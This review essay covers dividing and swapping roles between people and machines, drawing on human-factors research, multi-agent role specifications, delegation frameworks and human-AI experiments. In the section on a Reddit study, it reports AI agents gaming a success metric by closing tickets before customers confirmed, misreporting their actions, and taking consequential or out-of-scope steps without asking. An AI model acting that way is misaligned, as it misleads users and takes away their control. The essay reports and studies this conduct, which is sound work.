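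The levels can also change during the work. If the controller and the software can both analyse flight paths acceptably, either could take over when the other is overloaded, which engineers call dynamic allocation. Such handovers are routine, but only for functions that both parties are eligible to perform. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) draws on a review that treats allocation as a search through alternatives and their trade-offs, and adds trust and the design of people's jobs to those trade-offs.

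### How a replacement changes the other roles

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who work on the safety of complex systems, rejected dividing functions in advance. In their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*, they treat people and machines as a single system and ask how well it stays in control of what it is doing. They draw the system's boundary to suit the question: a driver and a car form one system, but for some purposes it helps to include the road and the traffic lights. This approach is close to Hutchins's treatment of the cockpit. It implies that improving one part may make the whole system worse.

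Woods and two colleagues coined the term "substitution myth" in 1997 for the idea that a machine can simply take a person's place. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Dekker and Woods argue that allocation methods based on substitution can't improve coordination. In their view, automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They want designers to ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

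In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with a GPS receiver that supplied its position to the autopilot. Soon after departure, the receiver's antenna cable came loose. The receiver began to estimate the position from the ship's speed and heading, without allowing for wind and current, and the autopilot steered by the estimate. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the position from the same receiver. About 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, some 17 miles off course.

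On Hutchins's navy ship, a large triangle on the chart warned the plotter of a bad bearing. On the *Royal Majesty*, a satellite receiver had taken over finding the position, but the officers still plotted it. Their plotting no longer checked the position because they were copying it from the receiver. They also had the new job of noticing when the receiver stopped using satellites, and the main visual sign of this was a few small letters on its display.

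Fitts's rule assumes that q(*x*, *r*) is the same whoever fills the other roles, so a designer can score each pairing separately. If Dekker and Woods are right, the score depends on the rest of the assignment. For example, plotting helped catch errors when observers supplied separate bearings, but hardly at all when one receiver supplied the position. This dependence makes interchangeability harder to achieve. Even if two occupants traded places and each did the new job well, V(*a*′) could differ from V(*a*) because the swap changed a third person's work. If the swap also changed what the two roles required, comparing V before and after would no longer isolate the effect of trading places.

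A designer who replaces one part of a system can't assume the other roles will stay the same, though they sometimes do. For example, an airline can usually replace an altimeter with another of the same model without changing how the pilots work. New human colleagues also change how a team works, so the effect isn't limited to machines, and the change may be for the better.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses a common change in which designers automate the normal running of an industrial process and leave the operator to handle abnormal conditions. This may expand the problems with the operator rather than remove them. For example, an operator who rarely runs the process by hand gets little practice for when the automation fails. De Winter and Dodou point out that the 1951 report had already urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and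 take over after a breakdown. The report also said that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some of their skill at flying by hand.

De Winter and Dodou also have a fair complaint about the critics. A control room designer has to decide whether to automate each function, and talk of partnership and complementarity doesn't give an explicit answer.

### What people and machines need from a teammate

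The psychologist Gary Klein and his co-authors tried to specify what working together requires. Joint activity depends on people being able to predict one another's attitudes and actions, according to Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*. The requirements that Klein, Woods and colleagues, in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, set for machines include these:

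- The parties agree, usually without saying so, to work together and to signal whether they are continuing.
- Each is predictable enough for the others to plan around.
- Each is directable, which means that the others can change what it does when priorities change.
- They maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share, and repair it when it breaks down.

Suppose a nurse and a program schedule operations together. A surgeon falls ill, the program rearranges the day without notifying the nurse, and she prepares the wrong operating theatre. She would have known roughly what a predictable program would do, and she could have told a directable one to keep an urgent patient's slot. To maintain common ground, the program would have had to notify her that the surgeon was ill. Woods calls capable machines that don't give such signals "strong silent automation".

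These requirements apply to humans and machines alike, so a brilliant surgeon who never tells anyone what she is about to do would fail them. They can't be tested on one teammate alone, just as an auditor's independence can't be judged without looking at the auditor's ties to the client. They can also conflict with ability. A program that adapts to every new situation may be harder to predict than a simpler one, and the team might do better with the simpler one.

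*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives designers a method for planning this cooperation. The designer breaks the task into steps and records who could perform each one, how reliably, and who could help or check. The designer then considers other arrangements, including one where performer and supporter trade places. In an invented example, a robot has to close a valve in a damaged factory while an operator watches through its camera.

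| Step | Robot performs, operator supports | Operator performs by remote control, robot supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the valve | The robot can do this alone | The operator can do this slowly, and the robot can warn of obstacles |
| Pick out the right valve | The robot sometimes gets this wrong, so the operator should check | The operator can do this reliably, but needs the robot's camera |
| Turn the valve | The robot can do this, and the operator can watch for slipping | The operator can do this only through the robot's arm |
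| Confirm that the flow has stopped | The robot can read the gauge, and the operator can check the factory's sensors | The operator can use the factory's sensors, and the robot can check the gauge |

At the first step, the team can switch arrangements and lose only time. At the second, the robot needs the operator's judgement and the operator needs the robot's camera, so neither can do it alone. The designer can also use the table to work out what to build. For instance, the robot must show the operator which valve it has chosen and wait for an answer before turning it. The table therefore supplies some of the concrete advice that critics of Fitts's list had not. It comes close to testing, step by step, whether the operator and the robot are each eligible for the other's role, but it doesn't measure whether the whole task turns out equally well.

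### Roles as software specifications

Programmers who build systems of many software agents have had to define roles precisely enough to implement them. Michael Wooldridge, Nicholas Jennings and David Kinny published Gaia, a method for doing this, in 2000. A Gaia role consists of responsibilities, permissions, activities that the holder performs alone, and protocols for dealing with other roles. One example is the role of keeping an office coffee pot full. Its holder has to refill the pot, tell the workers when there is fresh coffee, and make sure the stock never runs out. The holder may read the state of the pot and change the record of the stock. The specification would make sense for either a person or a program.

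MOISE+, which Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier introduced in 2002, also covers the organisation around the role. The designer specifies which roles have authority over others, how many agents may hold each role, which roles the same agent may combine, and which goals a role permits or obliges its holder to pursue. A scientific journal could use such rules to require two reviewers for every paper and to stop authors from reviewing their own work. The rule against reviewing one's own work is a relational requirement, like the auditor's.

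OMACS, a model by Scott DeLoach and colleagues, lists the capabilities each role requires and gives each agent a score from 0 to 1 for every capability. An agent that scores 0 on a required capability can't hold the role. The system searches for a good assignment, by default judging each one by the sum of the agents' scores in their roles, and can reassign roles when an agent fails.

These specifications are the clearest examples of open eligibility, and probably the closest existing match for the role protocols that Evans and colleagues want for AI agents. But they assume that separate scores can be added up, which Dekker and Woods reject. That assumption is safer among simple programs, whose protocols can spell out most of what each needs from the others, than on a ship's bridge, where people rely on unwritten habits. Agents built on language models are probably somewhere in between.

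### Delegation in both directions

In Gaia, a designer sets the roles before the system runs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, February 2026) proposes a framework for agents that hand out work as they go. In this framework, delegation includes transferring authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a task. The delegator, who hands over the task, and the delegatee, who accepts it, can each be human or AI.

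They list eleven characteristics of a task that should affect how a delegator hands it over. Three are especially relevant to the choice between a person and a machine:

- Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. Tests can check a piece of code, but open-ended research needs either a delegatee whom the delegator trusts or expensive supervision.
- Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. A draft email is reversible, and a sent one isn't.
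- Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference rather than fact, as it does for a logo.

If a part of the task is too hard to check, the delegator should keep dividing it until the available methods can check each piece. The delegator can then compare bids from people and agents on cost, speed, privacy and likely quality. Machines are often cheaper for routine work, but in critical fields the cost of monitoring them may make a person the better choice. The delegator should skip this process for small, safe tasks, where the overhead would exceed the savings.

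Suppose a school needs a poster for its summer concert and wants to email it to 600 parents. The framework might handle the job like this:

| Part of the task | Property | A teacher delegates to an AI agent | An AI agent delegates to a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the date and place right | Easy to verify | The agent fills them in, and software checks them against the school calendar | The teacher fills them in, and the agent checks them against the calendar |
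| Design the poster | Subjective | The agent offers drafts, and the teacher chooses one and asks for changes | The teacher designs it, and the agent asks the head teacher whether it suits the school |
| Email the parents | Irreversible | The agent asks the teacher to confirm before it sends anything | The teacher gets access only to this mailing list, and the head teacher confirms before the email goes out |

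The task has the same properties whether the teacher or the agent delegates it, but the safeguards differ. Checking the date is almost the same in both cases. For the design, the teacher can say what the school wants, but the agent has to ask someone. Tomašev and colleagues expect highly subjective tasks to need a "Human-as-Value-Specifier", a person who supplies the standard of success. Either a person or an AI may therefore delegate, but a person typically still sets part of the intention. The agent might not need to ask if the head teacher had already written down exactly what makes a good school poster, but few people can do that.

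Who delegates to whom also affects how the parties treat each other. In aviation, an authority gradient is a gap in rank or experience that hinders communication between crew members, so a junior may not challenge a mistaken captain. An AI delegatee may similarly go along with a bad request because training has made it too agreeable. A human delegatee may feel micromanaged by an algorithm. Tomašev and colleagues want contracts to protect the delegatee as well as the delegator, with compensation for cancelled tasks and a right to renegotiate when circumstances change.

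They also address the training problem that arose with the ship's navigators, whose juniors learned the trade by taking bearings. An AI delegator that always chose the cheapest competent worker would leave juniors with little to practise on. They suggest that the delegator sometimes give people work it would otherwise give to a machine, and choose tasks for juniors slightly beyond their present skills. By Fitts's rule, this would be a mistake every time, but it may be sensible if the system has to last for years.

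The paper is a proposal and has no experiments of its own, although it cites some in which AI systems delegated tasks to people. It also relies on checks that current software often lacks. For example, under A2A, a protocol that lets agents find and instruct one another, a delegator would accept a task the other agent had marked as completed without verifying it further. The rules on who is responsible for a long chain of delegation would need institutions as well as software.

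### What experimenters have set up

*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) defines human-agent teaming as collaboration in which people and agents pursue shared goals, distribute responsibilities, and continually coordinate and negotiate. Most experiments have involved something narrower. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews experiments on what researchers call human-AI teams and records what the people and the AI each did.

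The reviewers searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE and Web of Science for English-language papers published before April 2025, and found 552 records. Removing duplicates, books and other unsuitable items left 366. They then kept only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords, and dropped those that were off topic, were inaccessible, said too little about the team or only described how to build a system. Of the 119 papers left, 57 reported experiments, but four of these involved no AI. The final sample was 53 papers with 54 studies.

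Hughes and Habli counted a member as managing if it directed or supervised others with authority, and as advising if it gave professional help without authority. A study could fall into more than one category.

| | Studies in which they managed others | Studies in which they advised others |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 4 |
| AI | 2 | 32 |

The largest group, with 18 studies, paired one person with one AI assistant. In a typical study, the person estimated the price of a house, saw the AI's estimate and then chose a final figure. Hughes and Habli question whether the AI in such studies is a teammate or just a tool, since the person could do the whole task alone and always makes the final decision.

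In 42 of the 54 studies, the team members could not do each other's jobs because of differences in skill, information or permission. In the other 12, each member could perform every part. Some of these used *Rocket League*, a football game played with cars, in which the person and the AI both drove and tried to score. Swapping their roles would mean very little, since they already had the same one. A swap would be more informative in the three studies where one member led throughout even though both could do all the work.

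The counts reflect the experimenters' choices, so they are poor evidence that AI systems manage badly. If the designer of an experiment gives the person the final decision, the AI can only advise, however good it is. The sample also leaves out studies that use other terms, such as "human-autonomy teaming", and predates the newest agents. The first author did the screening and coding, and had to adapt categories that psychologists had made for all-human teams.

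Ride-hailing and logistics companies have for years used software to assign jobs to workers, put the jobs in order and set performance measures. Tomašev and colleagues cite a growing body of research that links these systems to stress, health risks and worse jobs, and they say that AI-to-human delegation does not yet take people's welfare into account. A driver usually can't get the app to change a route that leaves her no time for lunch, so the software fails Klein's test of being directable.

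## Whether intention-setting and execution can be separated and reversed

A client and a builder can trade places only if choosing a kitchen and fitting one are two different roles. But a builder who carries out the client's plan also sets intentions for the plumber, for example by deciding where the pipes go. Cases like this suggest an argument against the whole idea of a swap:

1. Two occupants can exchange roles only if the roles are distinct.
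2. Whoever sets an intention leaves part of it open.
3. Whoever executes it has to fill in the open part, which means adopting further aims.
4. So the executor sets intentions too.
5. So intention-setting and execution are not distinct roles, and nobody can exchange them.

The second and third steps have good support in the philosophy of action. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans, and argues that plans are usually partial when people adopt them. Someone who decides in March to visit her sister in June may not have chosen between the train and the car. Her plan commits her to making that choice in time, and it rules out anything that doesn't fit, such as agreeing to work that week. Choosing the train gives her a new intention, which raises smaller questions. If one person sets the goal and another carries it out, the second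 person makes many of these later choices.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made a similar point in *Intention* (1957). She argued that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the agent "Why?" and expect a reason. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down, works a pump, fills a house's water tank and poisons the people inside. These are four descriptions of one action, and each explains the one before it. Anscombe also held that people who act intentionally have "practical knowledge": they know what they are doing without observing themselves. An executor has this knowledge of the means he chooses, so he intends them.

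But her example also shows where the argument goes wrong. Suppose somebody hired the man to fill the tank and didn't mention the poison. He intends to pump and to fill the tank, but only his employer intends to poison anyone. Both contribute intentions to the same action, at different levels. The fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth, because the executor's aims are subordinate to the setter's. This matters when their aims conflict. If the shortest route for the pipes would leave no room for the client's table, the builder has to find another route. He may set any aims that fit the client's description of the kitchen, but he has no authority to change that description.

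Intention-setting and execution can be separated to the extent that whoever sets the intention can state the goal, its limits and the standard of success before the work starts. A client who says she will know the right kitchen when she sees it can't do this, because she will learn what she wants partly from the builder's drawings. She and the builder are then both setting the intention, and if they traded places, each would take over a mix of intention-setting and execution.

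### What people leave open when they instruct AI agents

People who give work to AI agents have the same difficulty. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that an instruction such as "fix a piece of code" leaves the agent to decide how. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find accounts of agents that had handled a task in a way the user didn't expect, leaving out cases where the agent lacked the ability. They sorted the 6,623 failures they found into 23 categories, several of which concern how much of the user's intention the agent may fill in.

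| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected course | 11.5% |
| Worked on things outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Made a plan the user didn't expect, such as an overcomplicated one | 1.8% |
| Asked for permission when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |
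| Acted outside its assigned role | 0.8% |

Users complained both about agents that didn't ask and about agents that asked too often. Instructions rarely specify which choices need permission, so the agent has to infer which ones do. One user wanted recommendations about a document, and the agent started rewriting it. Another user measured an agent by how quickly it resolved customer support tickets, and it began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed the fix. That agent only chose how to pursue its goal, which is an executor's job, but its choice replaced the standard of success the user had in mind.

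The percentages are shares of complaints, largely from people who write code, so they don't measure how often each failure happens. When Mittal and colleagues described the failures to 73 experienced users, the failures those users had met most often differed from the ones reported most often on Reddit. Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from about 31% to 21% of the reports over the 18 months. Newer agents may be better at keeping to what users specify, or users may have moved on to larger tasks and other complaints.

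Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, worry instead that an AI system can't properly hold either role. They imagine a man who draws a robot and can explain why he shaded it as he did. If an AI tool draws the robot's arm, he can only say that this is how the tool rendered it, so he has lost some of his practical knowledge. He might not know why a human partner shaded the arm that way either, but he could defer to the partner. They take this idea of deference from the philosopher Ben Laurence and give the example of a sailor hauling a rope in a storm. The sailor may not know the full plan, but the captain does, and the sailor can explain his work in terms of what the whole crew is doing. Zhang and Varshney say that people can't defer to an AI system in this way because it lacks the consciousness needed to exchange reasons.

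If they are right, reversing the roles doesn't help. A person who instructs an AI system can't explain parts of the result, and a person who takes instructions from one has nobody to ask. However, they mostly assume that AI systems lack consciousness, and it isn't obvious that deferring to a system requires it to be conscious. The sailor needs the captain to have a plan and to be able to explain it truthfully. Current agents can write plans and answer questions about them. A more practical concern is whether their answers are true. In about 10% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found, the agent misreported its actions, for instance by claiming to have updated a file that it hadn't. People misreport their work too, so this is a reason to check an agent's account and perhaps to defer to it less, but it doesn't rule out deferring to it.

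### Hand-and-brain chess

Few real tasks divide as neatly as hand-and-brain chess, in which two partners share every move. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" then chooses a legal move with a piece of that type. The brain can't say which knight to move or where. In the usual version, the partners keep their roles for the whole game.

The brain and the hand have separate jobs, and every turn needs both. Swapping roles can't change what counts as winning, because the rules of chess set the goal. The game therefore tests only part of intention-setting, since the brain limits what the hand may do but neither partner chooses the goal.

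Swapping roles can still change the result. Suppose Ana and Ben are partners in a position where the best knight move is worth 10 points, another knight move is worth 2, and the best rook move is worth 7. Ana judges all three correctly. Ben wrongly thinks the weaker knight move is the best on the board, but he would find the best rook move if he had to move a rook.

- If Ben is the brain, he says "knight", and Ana plays the move worth 10.
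- If Ana is the brain and says "knight", Ben plays the move worth 2. She does better to say "rook", and they get 7.

The brain therefore has to predict the partner as well as judge the position. It should predict which move the hand would make with each type of piece, then name the type whose predicted move is best. This may not be the type that has the best available move. If both partners ranked all moves the same way, the brain could name the type of the best move and the hand would play it, so it wouldn't matter who held which role. If they judge positions differently, swapping roles could change the move played.

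In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025, revised 2026), Nargund, Caetano and colleagues let people choose their role before every move of a chess game. They recruited 21 players aged 18 to 29 from a local chess club, with ratings from 400 (beginner) to 2200 (advanced club player). Each player's partner was Maia, a chess program trained to predict human moves, including mistakes. The researchers set Maia to play at 1500, an intermediate club level, and told the players only that their partner was an AI. After practising on four positions, each player teamed up with Maia for one full game against a bot rated close to the player's own level. Cameras recorded the players' gaze and facial expressions.

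The pairs won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4. Over 1,167 moves, the players chose to be the hand 609 times and the brain 558 times. They changed roles on 405 moves, or about 35%. Before playing, 13 of the 21 players said they would rather be the brain with a weaker or equal partner, and 14 said they would rather be the hand with a stronger one.

In interviews, the players gave several reasons for their choices:

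- Some became the hand when they had too many options, because the AI's choice of piece narrowed them down.
- Some became the brain to protect valuable pieces. One wanted to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in".
- Some used an obvious move as a test. One became the hand to see whether the AI would choose a piece that was under attack and needed to move.
- Time pressure worked in both directions. One player avoided being the brain because it took "double thinking", about the piece and about what the AI would do with it. Another chose to be the brain because the AI would then move quickly.

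Two players came to suspect the AI was playing badly on purpose. They were probably wrong, since Maia makes humanlike mistakes by design, but the suspicion still affected which role they took. The roles depended on what players believed about their partner as well as on its actual strength.

Many players felt that the brain had more control, although the hand decides where the piece goes. One said that as the hand they would start "second-guessing" after the AI had picked a piece, and that they preferred to have an idea as the brain and watch the AI probably carry it out. Someone having a kitchen built may feel in charge for a similar reason, even though the builder makes far more of the decisions. This feeling is not a reliable measure of influence. The brain has little to decide if only one piece can usefully move, and the hand decides most of what happens if it has ten knight moves to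 choose from.

Nargund and colleagues then compared moves where players switched roles with moves where they didn't, leaving out opening moves and positions that one side had all but won. Players looked around the board more before switching. Positions before a switch scored about the same as others on a standard measure of how critical a position is, so players may have been reacting to how hard the position felt. Moves after a switch were worse, with an average loss of 79 hundredths of a pawn by a chess engine's estimate, compared with 60 for other moves. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between players, the expected loss was 29% higher after a switch.

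Switching may not have caused the worse moves. Players chose when to switch, and they may have done so in confusing positions where they would have played badly in either role. Each move also combines a choice by the player with a choice by the AI, so Maia's choices may account for some of the loss. Researchers could separate these explanations by making some players switch at random. Nargund and colleagues suggest that people may not know which division of work suits the position, and that thinking about roles may take effort away from the game.

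They also trained a program to predict switches, which scored 0.56 on a measure where random guessing would score 0.39 and perfect prediction 1. Most of this came from the position on the board, since a version that used only the position scored 0.51. A version that used only gaze and timing scored 0.42, barely above guessing. Software that relies on a webcam therefore can't yet reliably offer to trade roles at the right moment.

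The sample was small, and 18 of the 21 players were men. Each played a single game with an AI partner of fixed strength, much better than the weakest players and much worse than the strongest. Nobody played whole games as the hand and then as the brain, so the study can't establish whether player and AI were interchangeable. It does show that people don't treat the roles as equivalent, even in a game where both partners share a goal and either can do both jobs.

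### When the AI hands out the work

The chess players decided for themselves who did what. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (working paper 2019, journal article 2022), instead compared people who could pass work to an AI with an AI that could pass work to people.

The task was to classify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. For each photograph, participants chose one of ten possible answers, each shown with a name and 13 example pictures. The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and earned five cents for each correct answer. The AI was Inception v3, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, which gives each possible answer a score that can be read as the probability that the answer is right. The first experiment, with 449 people, had the following results.

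| Arrangement | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72% |
| People who could pass images to the AI | 74% |
| AI alone | 77% |
| AI that could pass images to people | 87% |
| Best possible division, chosen with hindsight | 90% |

The human-AI pair outperformed the AI alone only when the AI delegated. People's small gain from delegating was not statistically significant, and they still did worse than the AI. Participants knew how accurate the AI was, and they would have scored 77% by delegating all 100 images to it.

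The AI's rule was to pass an image to a person if its score for its best answer was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise to answer itself. The delegation was simulated. 146 people classified all 100 images, and the researchers worked out afterwards which of their answers the AI would have used. Of the 146 resulting human-AI pairs, 143 did at least as well as the AI alone.

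This method makes the two cases comparable, because people did the same task in both. But it can't show how people would respond to getting only the images that were difficult for a machine. They might enjoy the challenge, as Fügener and colleagues hope, or resent it.

In this experiment, both parties could classify images and delegate. Reversing who delegated raised V, the joint performance, from 74% to 87%. The parties were clearly not interchangeable, because they differed in their skill at deciding who should do what. This difference doesn't concern the goal, which the researchers had fixed before either party started.

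### Knowing what one can and can't do

Delegating at random wouldn't have helped. If people pass on a randomly chosen share *d* of the images, the expected accuracy is (1 − *d*) × 72% + *d* × 77%, which is never more than 77%. To beat both parties working alone, the delegator has to keep the images it would get right and pass on the ones it would get wrong. That takes metaknowledge, the ability to tell which tasks one can do well.

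Fügener and colleagues found that people had metaknowledge about easy images but not about hard ones. Among images that at least 70% of people could classify, participants delegated the harder ones more often. Among the rest, how often they delegated had no clear relation to difficulty.

Other possible explanations were that people hadn't thought of a good strategy or didn't want to rely on a machine. The researchers tested both with another 453 participants, who rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every image unless their certainty was 4, and applied that rule automatically for a third group.

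| Group | Images delegated | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose | 13% | 74.8% |
| Advised to follow the rule | 34% | 76.7% |
| Rule applied automatically | 34% | 77.5% |

People were willing to use the AI, since they delegated more than twice as often once they had the rule. But even with the automatic rule, the pair only did as well as the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues conclude that poor metaknowledge was the main cause, and that people don't notice this limitation in themselves.

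That conclusion seems right, although it would be too strong to say that people lack metaknowledge. Of the images they kept, participants who were free to choose got 43% right when they were least certain and 87% right when they were most certain, so their certainty was informative but not precise enough. The comparison with the AI is slightly unfair to people, because they had only a four-point scale, while the AI had a fine-grained score and a threshold that the researchers had taken from data on human performance. Some participants in the third group may also have claimed to be certain so that they could keep an image.

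In 2021, the researchers gave 141 people the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image, but this feedback didn't noticeably change their accuracy or how often they delegated, compared with 149 people who received none. In a further experiment, they lowered the resolution of the images, which reduced the AI's accuracy to 54%. People working alone scored 48%. An AI that passed images to people when its score was below 0.5 would have reached about 63%, so it still had an advantage as a delegator on images harder than those it had learned from.

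A good delegator also has to judge the other party. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults checked grammar, planned a day's travel and answered questions about pictures with what they took to be a single AI assistant. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Before each of the ten rounds in a task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

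Biswas and colleagues found that participants adjusted their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating probabilities on new evidence. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, and holds that belief about as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. After one more correct answer, the rule raises the estimate by (1 − 0.6) ÷ 11, or about 3.6 percentage points. With an adjustment about half that size, the estimate would rise by less than 2 points.

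Participants also carried beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Those who rated it 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Some carryover is reasonable, because a real system that does well at one task may well be good at others. Biswas and colleagues count it as a mistake because the scripted accuracies were unrelated, but participants couldn't have known that.

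People delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. Misjudging either their own ability or the AI's can therefore lead people to delegate badly. The AI's accuracy levels were artificial, and 30% on grammar doesn't describe current language models well, so the study is better evidence about how people learn than about how much they should delegate.

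### How far the result carries over

Fügener and colleagues calculated their AI-led results, but other researchers have had an AI assign images to people. In a 2023 experiment with 196 participants, Patrick Hemmer and colleagues found that people performed better and were more satisfied with the task when an AI delegated images to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so. The researchers attribute the improvement to people's greater belief in their own ability. Some of the gain could also come from the AI sending people images that suit them.

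*Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes software from the company Vara that examines breast scans, handles the cases it is confident about, and refers the others to a radiologist. In the evaluation it cites, this arrangement was better at both finding cancers and clearing healthy patients than either the software or a radiologist alone, and it reduced the radiologist's workload.

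They analyse such cases with principal-agent theory, which economists developed for relationships in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to act for it. The principal may not know how capable the agent is before the work starts (hidden information), and once it starts, may not be able to see whether the agent is acting in its interest (hidden action). If the AI delegates to people, it becomes the principal, and those people may be less able than it expects or may not be trying very hard.

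In the image experiments, for example, people who could delegate got 74% of the images right in 2018, but a similar group got only 53% right in 2021 on the same task and platform. Fügener and colleagues note that other researchers also found worse performance on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic. An AI that relied on the 2018 figure would have overrated the 2021 workers. Its rule is fairly tolerant of such errors, though. With the low-resolution images, the AI-led pair would have beaten both the person and the AI working alone at any threshold below 0.95.

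Guggenberger and colleagues limit their study to tasks that either party could carry out, and by "the human" they mean the person working with the AI, not the people who built it. This makes the reversal look more complete than it is. Vara's software decides which scans a radiologist sees, but other people set the aim of finding cancers and decided how many false alarms to accept. The researchers likewise set the image classifier's threshold. In these cases, the AI takes over the allocation of work, while people still choose the goal.

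It is also unclear whether newer AI systems judge their own accuracy as well as Inception v3, which estimated that it would get about 77% of the images right and got 77 out of 100. Language models often express their confidence in words, and users don't find it very reliable. Of the 17 people whom Mittal and colleagues asked about agents that sound more certain than they should, 13 had encountered one. An agent that is sure of everything would keep every task, and the 10-point gain over working alone would disappear. The advantage that Fügener and colleagues found therefore depends on the delegator having good metaknowledge, and a designer who wants an AI to delegate should test whether it does. The same applies under frameworks such as the one from Tomašev and colleagues, where either a person or an AI may delegate.

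### Language models in the user's place

In an ordinary chat, the user sets the intention and the assistant executes it. Users say what they want, add limits as they think of them, and decide when an answer is good enough. Because testing an assistant on thousands of real people is slow and expensive, researchers often instruct a second language model to play the user. These simulations show what happens when a model trained to execute intentions sets them instead.

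An early system of this kind was CAMEL, which Guohao Li and colleagues released in 2023. It assigned the roles of user and assistant to two language-model agents and had them work on a task without further help. In one example, an agent playing a stock trader instructed an agent playing a programmer to develop a trading program. Sometimes the roles flipped and the assistant began instructing the user, so the researchers added an explicit rule against this to the prompts. Both agents could run on the same model, so a difference in ability doesn't explain the failure. The models are now old, but similar problems have persisted.

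In 2025, Tarek Naous and colleagues reported in *Flipping the Dialogue* that assistants are poor at playing the user, and that better assistants are worse at it. Real users often write short, untidy requests and reveal what they need over several messages, whereas assistants write complete, orderly messages. The researchers trained separate models on the users' side of real conversations, and these behaved more like people. When one of these models, rather than an assistant, played the user in mathematics and coding conversations, the success rate of GPT-4o as the tested assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Tests that use an assistant as the user can therefore make other assistants look better than they are.

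Agents can also drift out of a role after starting well. An agent acting for a customer might, for example, begin to talk as though it were the seller. Sarath Shekkizhar and colleagues called this "echoing" in a 2025 study of conversations between agents with different roles and aims. They found it in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, and it became more common as conversations grew longer. Requiring the agents to reply in a fixed structure reduced it to about 9%. This suggests that a clear protocol can help keep agents in their roles, although it doesn't make them good at those roles.

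The likely cause is how developers turn a language model into an assistant. A model first learns to continue all sorts of text, including both sides of conversations. Developers then train it on the assistant's side, rewarding replies that are thorough, polite and helpful. A habit of going along with the other party is useful to an assistant, which works on someone else's goal, but harmful when the model plays the user, who has to hold on to a goal, reject answers that miss it, and stop when it has been met. Of the 17 people Mittal and colleagues asked about this habit, 15 had experienced AI agents giving way to the user against the evidence.

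People specialise too, and a plumber who has spent 20 years following other people's designs may be a hesitant client. But he has also had to decide what he wanted as a customer in shops and restaurants. Developers give an assistant much less practice of this kind in its final training. The difference comes from training rather than from being a machine, since the models that Naous and colleagues trained on users' messages did better in the user's role. A machine may therefore be able to fill either role after suitable training, but a model already trained for one role can't simply trade places with its partner.

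Writing like a user is also easier than setting an intention. In most simulations, researchers tell the model what the user is trying to achieve, and the model has to express it convincingly. The model takes the user's place in the conversation, but it is still executing in the sense used for the client and the builder, because someone else set the goal. To test intention-setting itself, researchers would have to let the model choose a goal and find some way to judge the choice. They would also have to decide whose standards to use, the same problem that arose when the builder chose the kitchen.

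## What happens to role-swapping when capabilities differ

An invented example shows how much swapping roles can reduce a project's success when a person and a machine with different strengths run it together. Each has one score from 0 to 1 for setting intentions and another for execution, and the project's success is the intention-setter's score multiplied by the executor's. The person scores 0.9 for intentions and 0.5 for execution. The machine scores 0.6 and 0.95, and its developers later raise its scores to 0.97 and 0.99.

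| Sets the intention | Executes | Result with the first machine | Result with the improved machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Machine | 0.855 | 0.891 |
| Machine | Person | 0.300 | 0.485 |
| Machine | Machine | 0.570 | 0.960 |
| Person | Person | 0.450 | 0.450 |

With the first machine, swapping roles cuts the pair's result from 0.855 to 0.30, because both partners then do the job they are worse at. If the person sets the intention, the pair beats either partner working alone, which is synergy. The improved machine raises the pair's best result slightly, to 0.891, but the machine would reach 0.960 alone, which comparing only the two role assignments would not reveal.

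Under this formula, swapping roles makes no difference if the ratio between the two scores is the same for both partners. Suppose a person scores 0.8 on one job and 0.4 on the other, and a machine scores 0.9 and 0.45. They get 0.36 in either arrangement, so they are interchangeable even though the machine is better at both jobs. The machine alone would get 0.405, so an interchangeable pair can still do worse than one of its members working alone.

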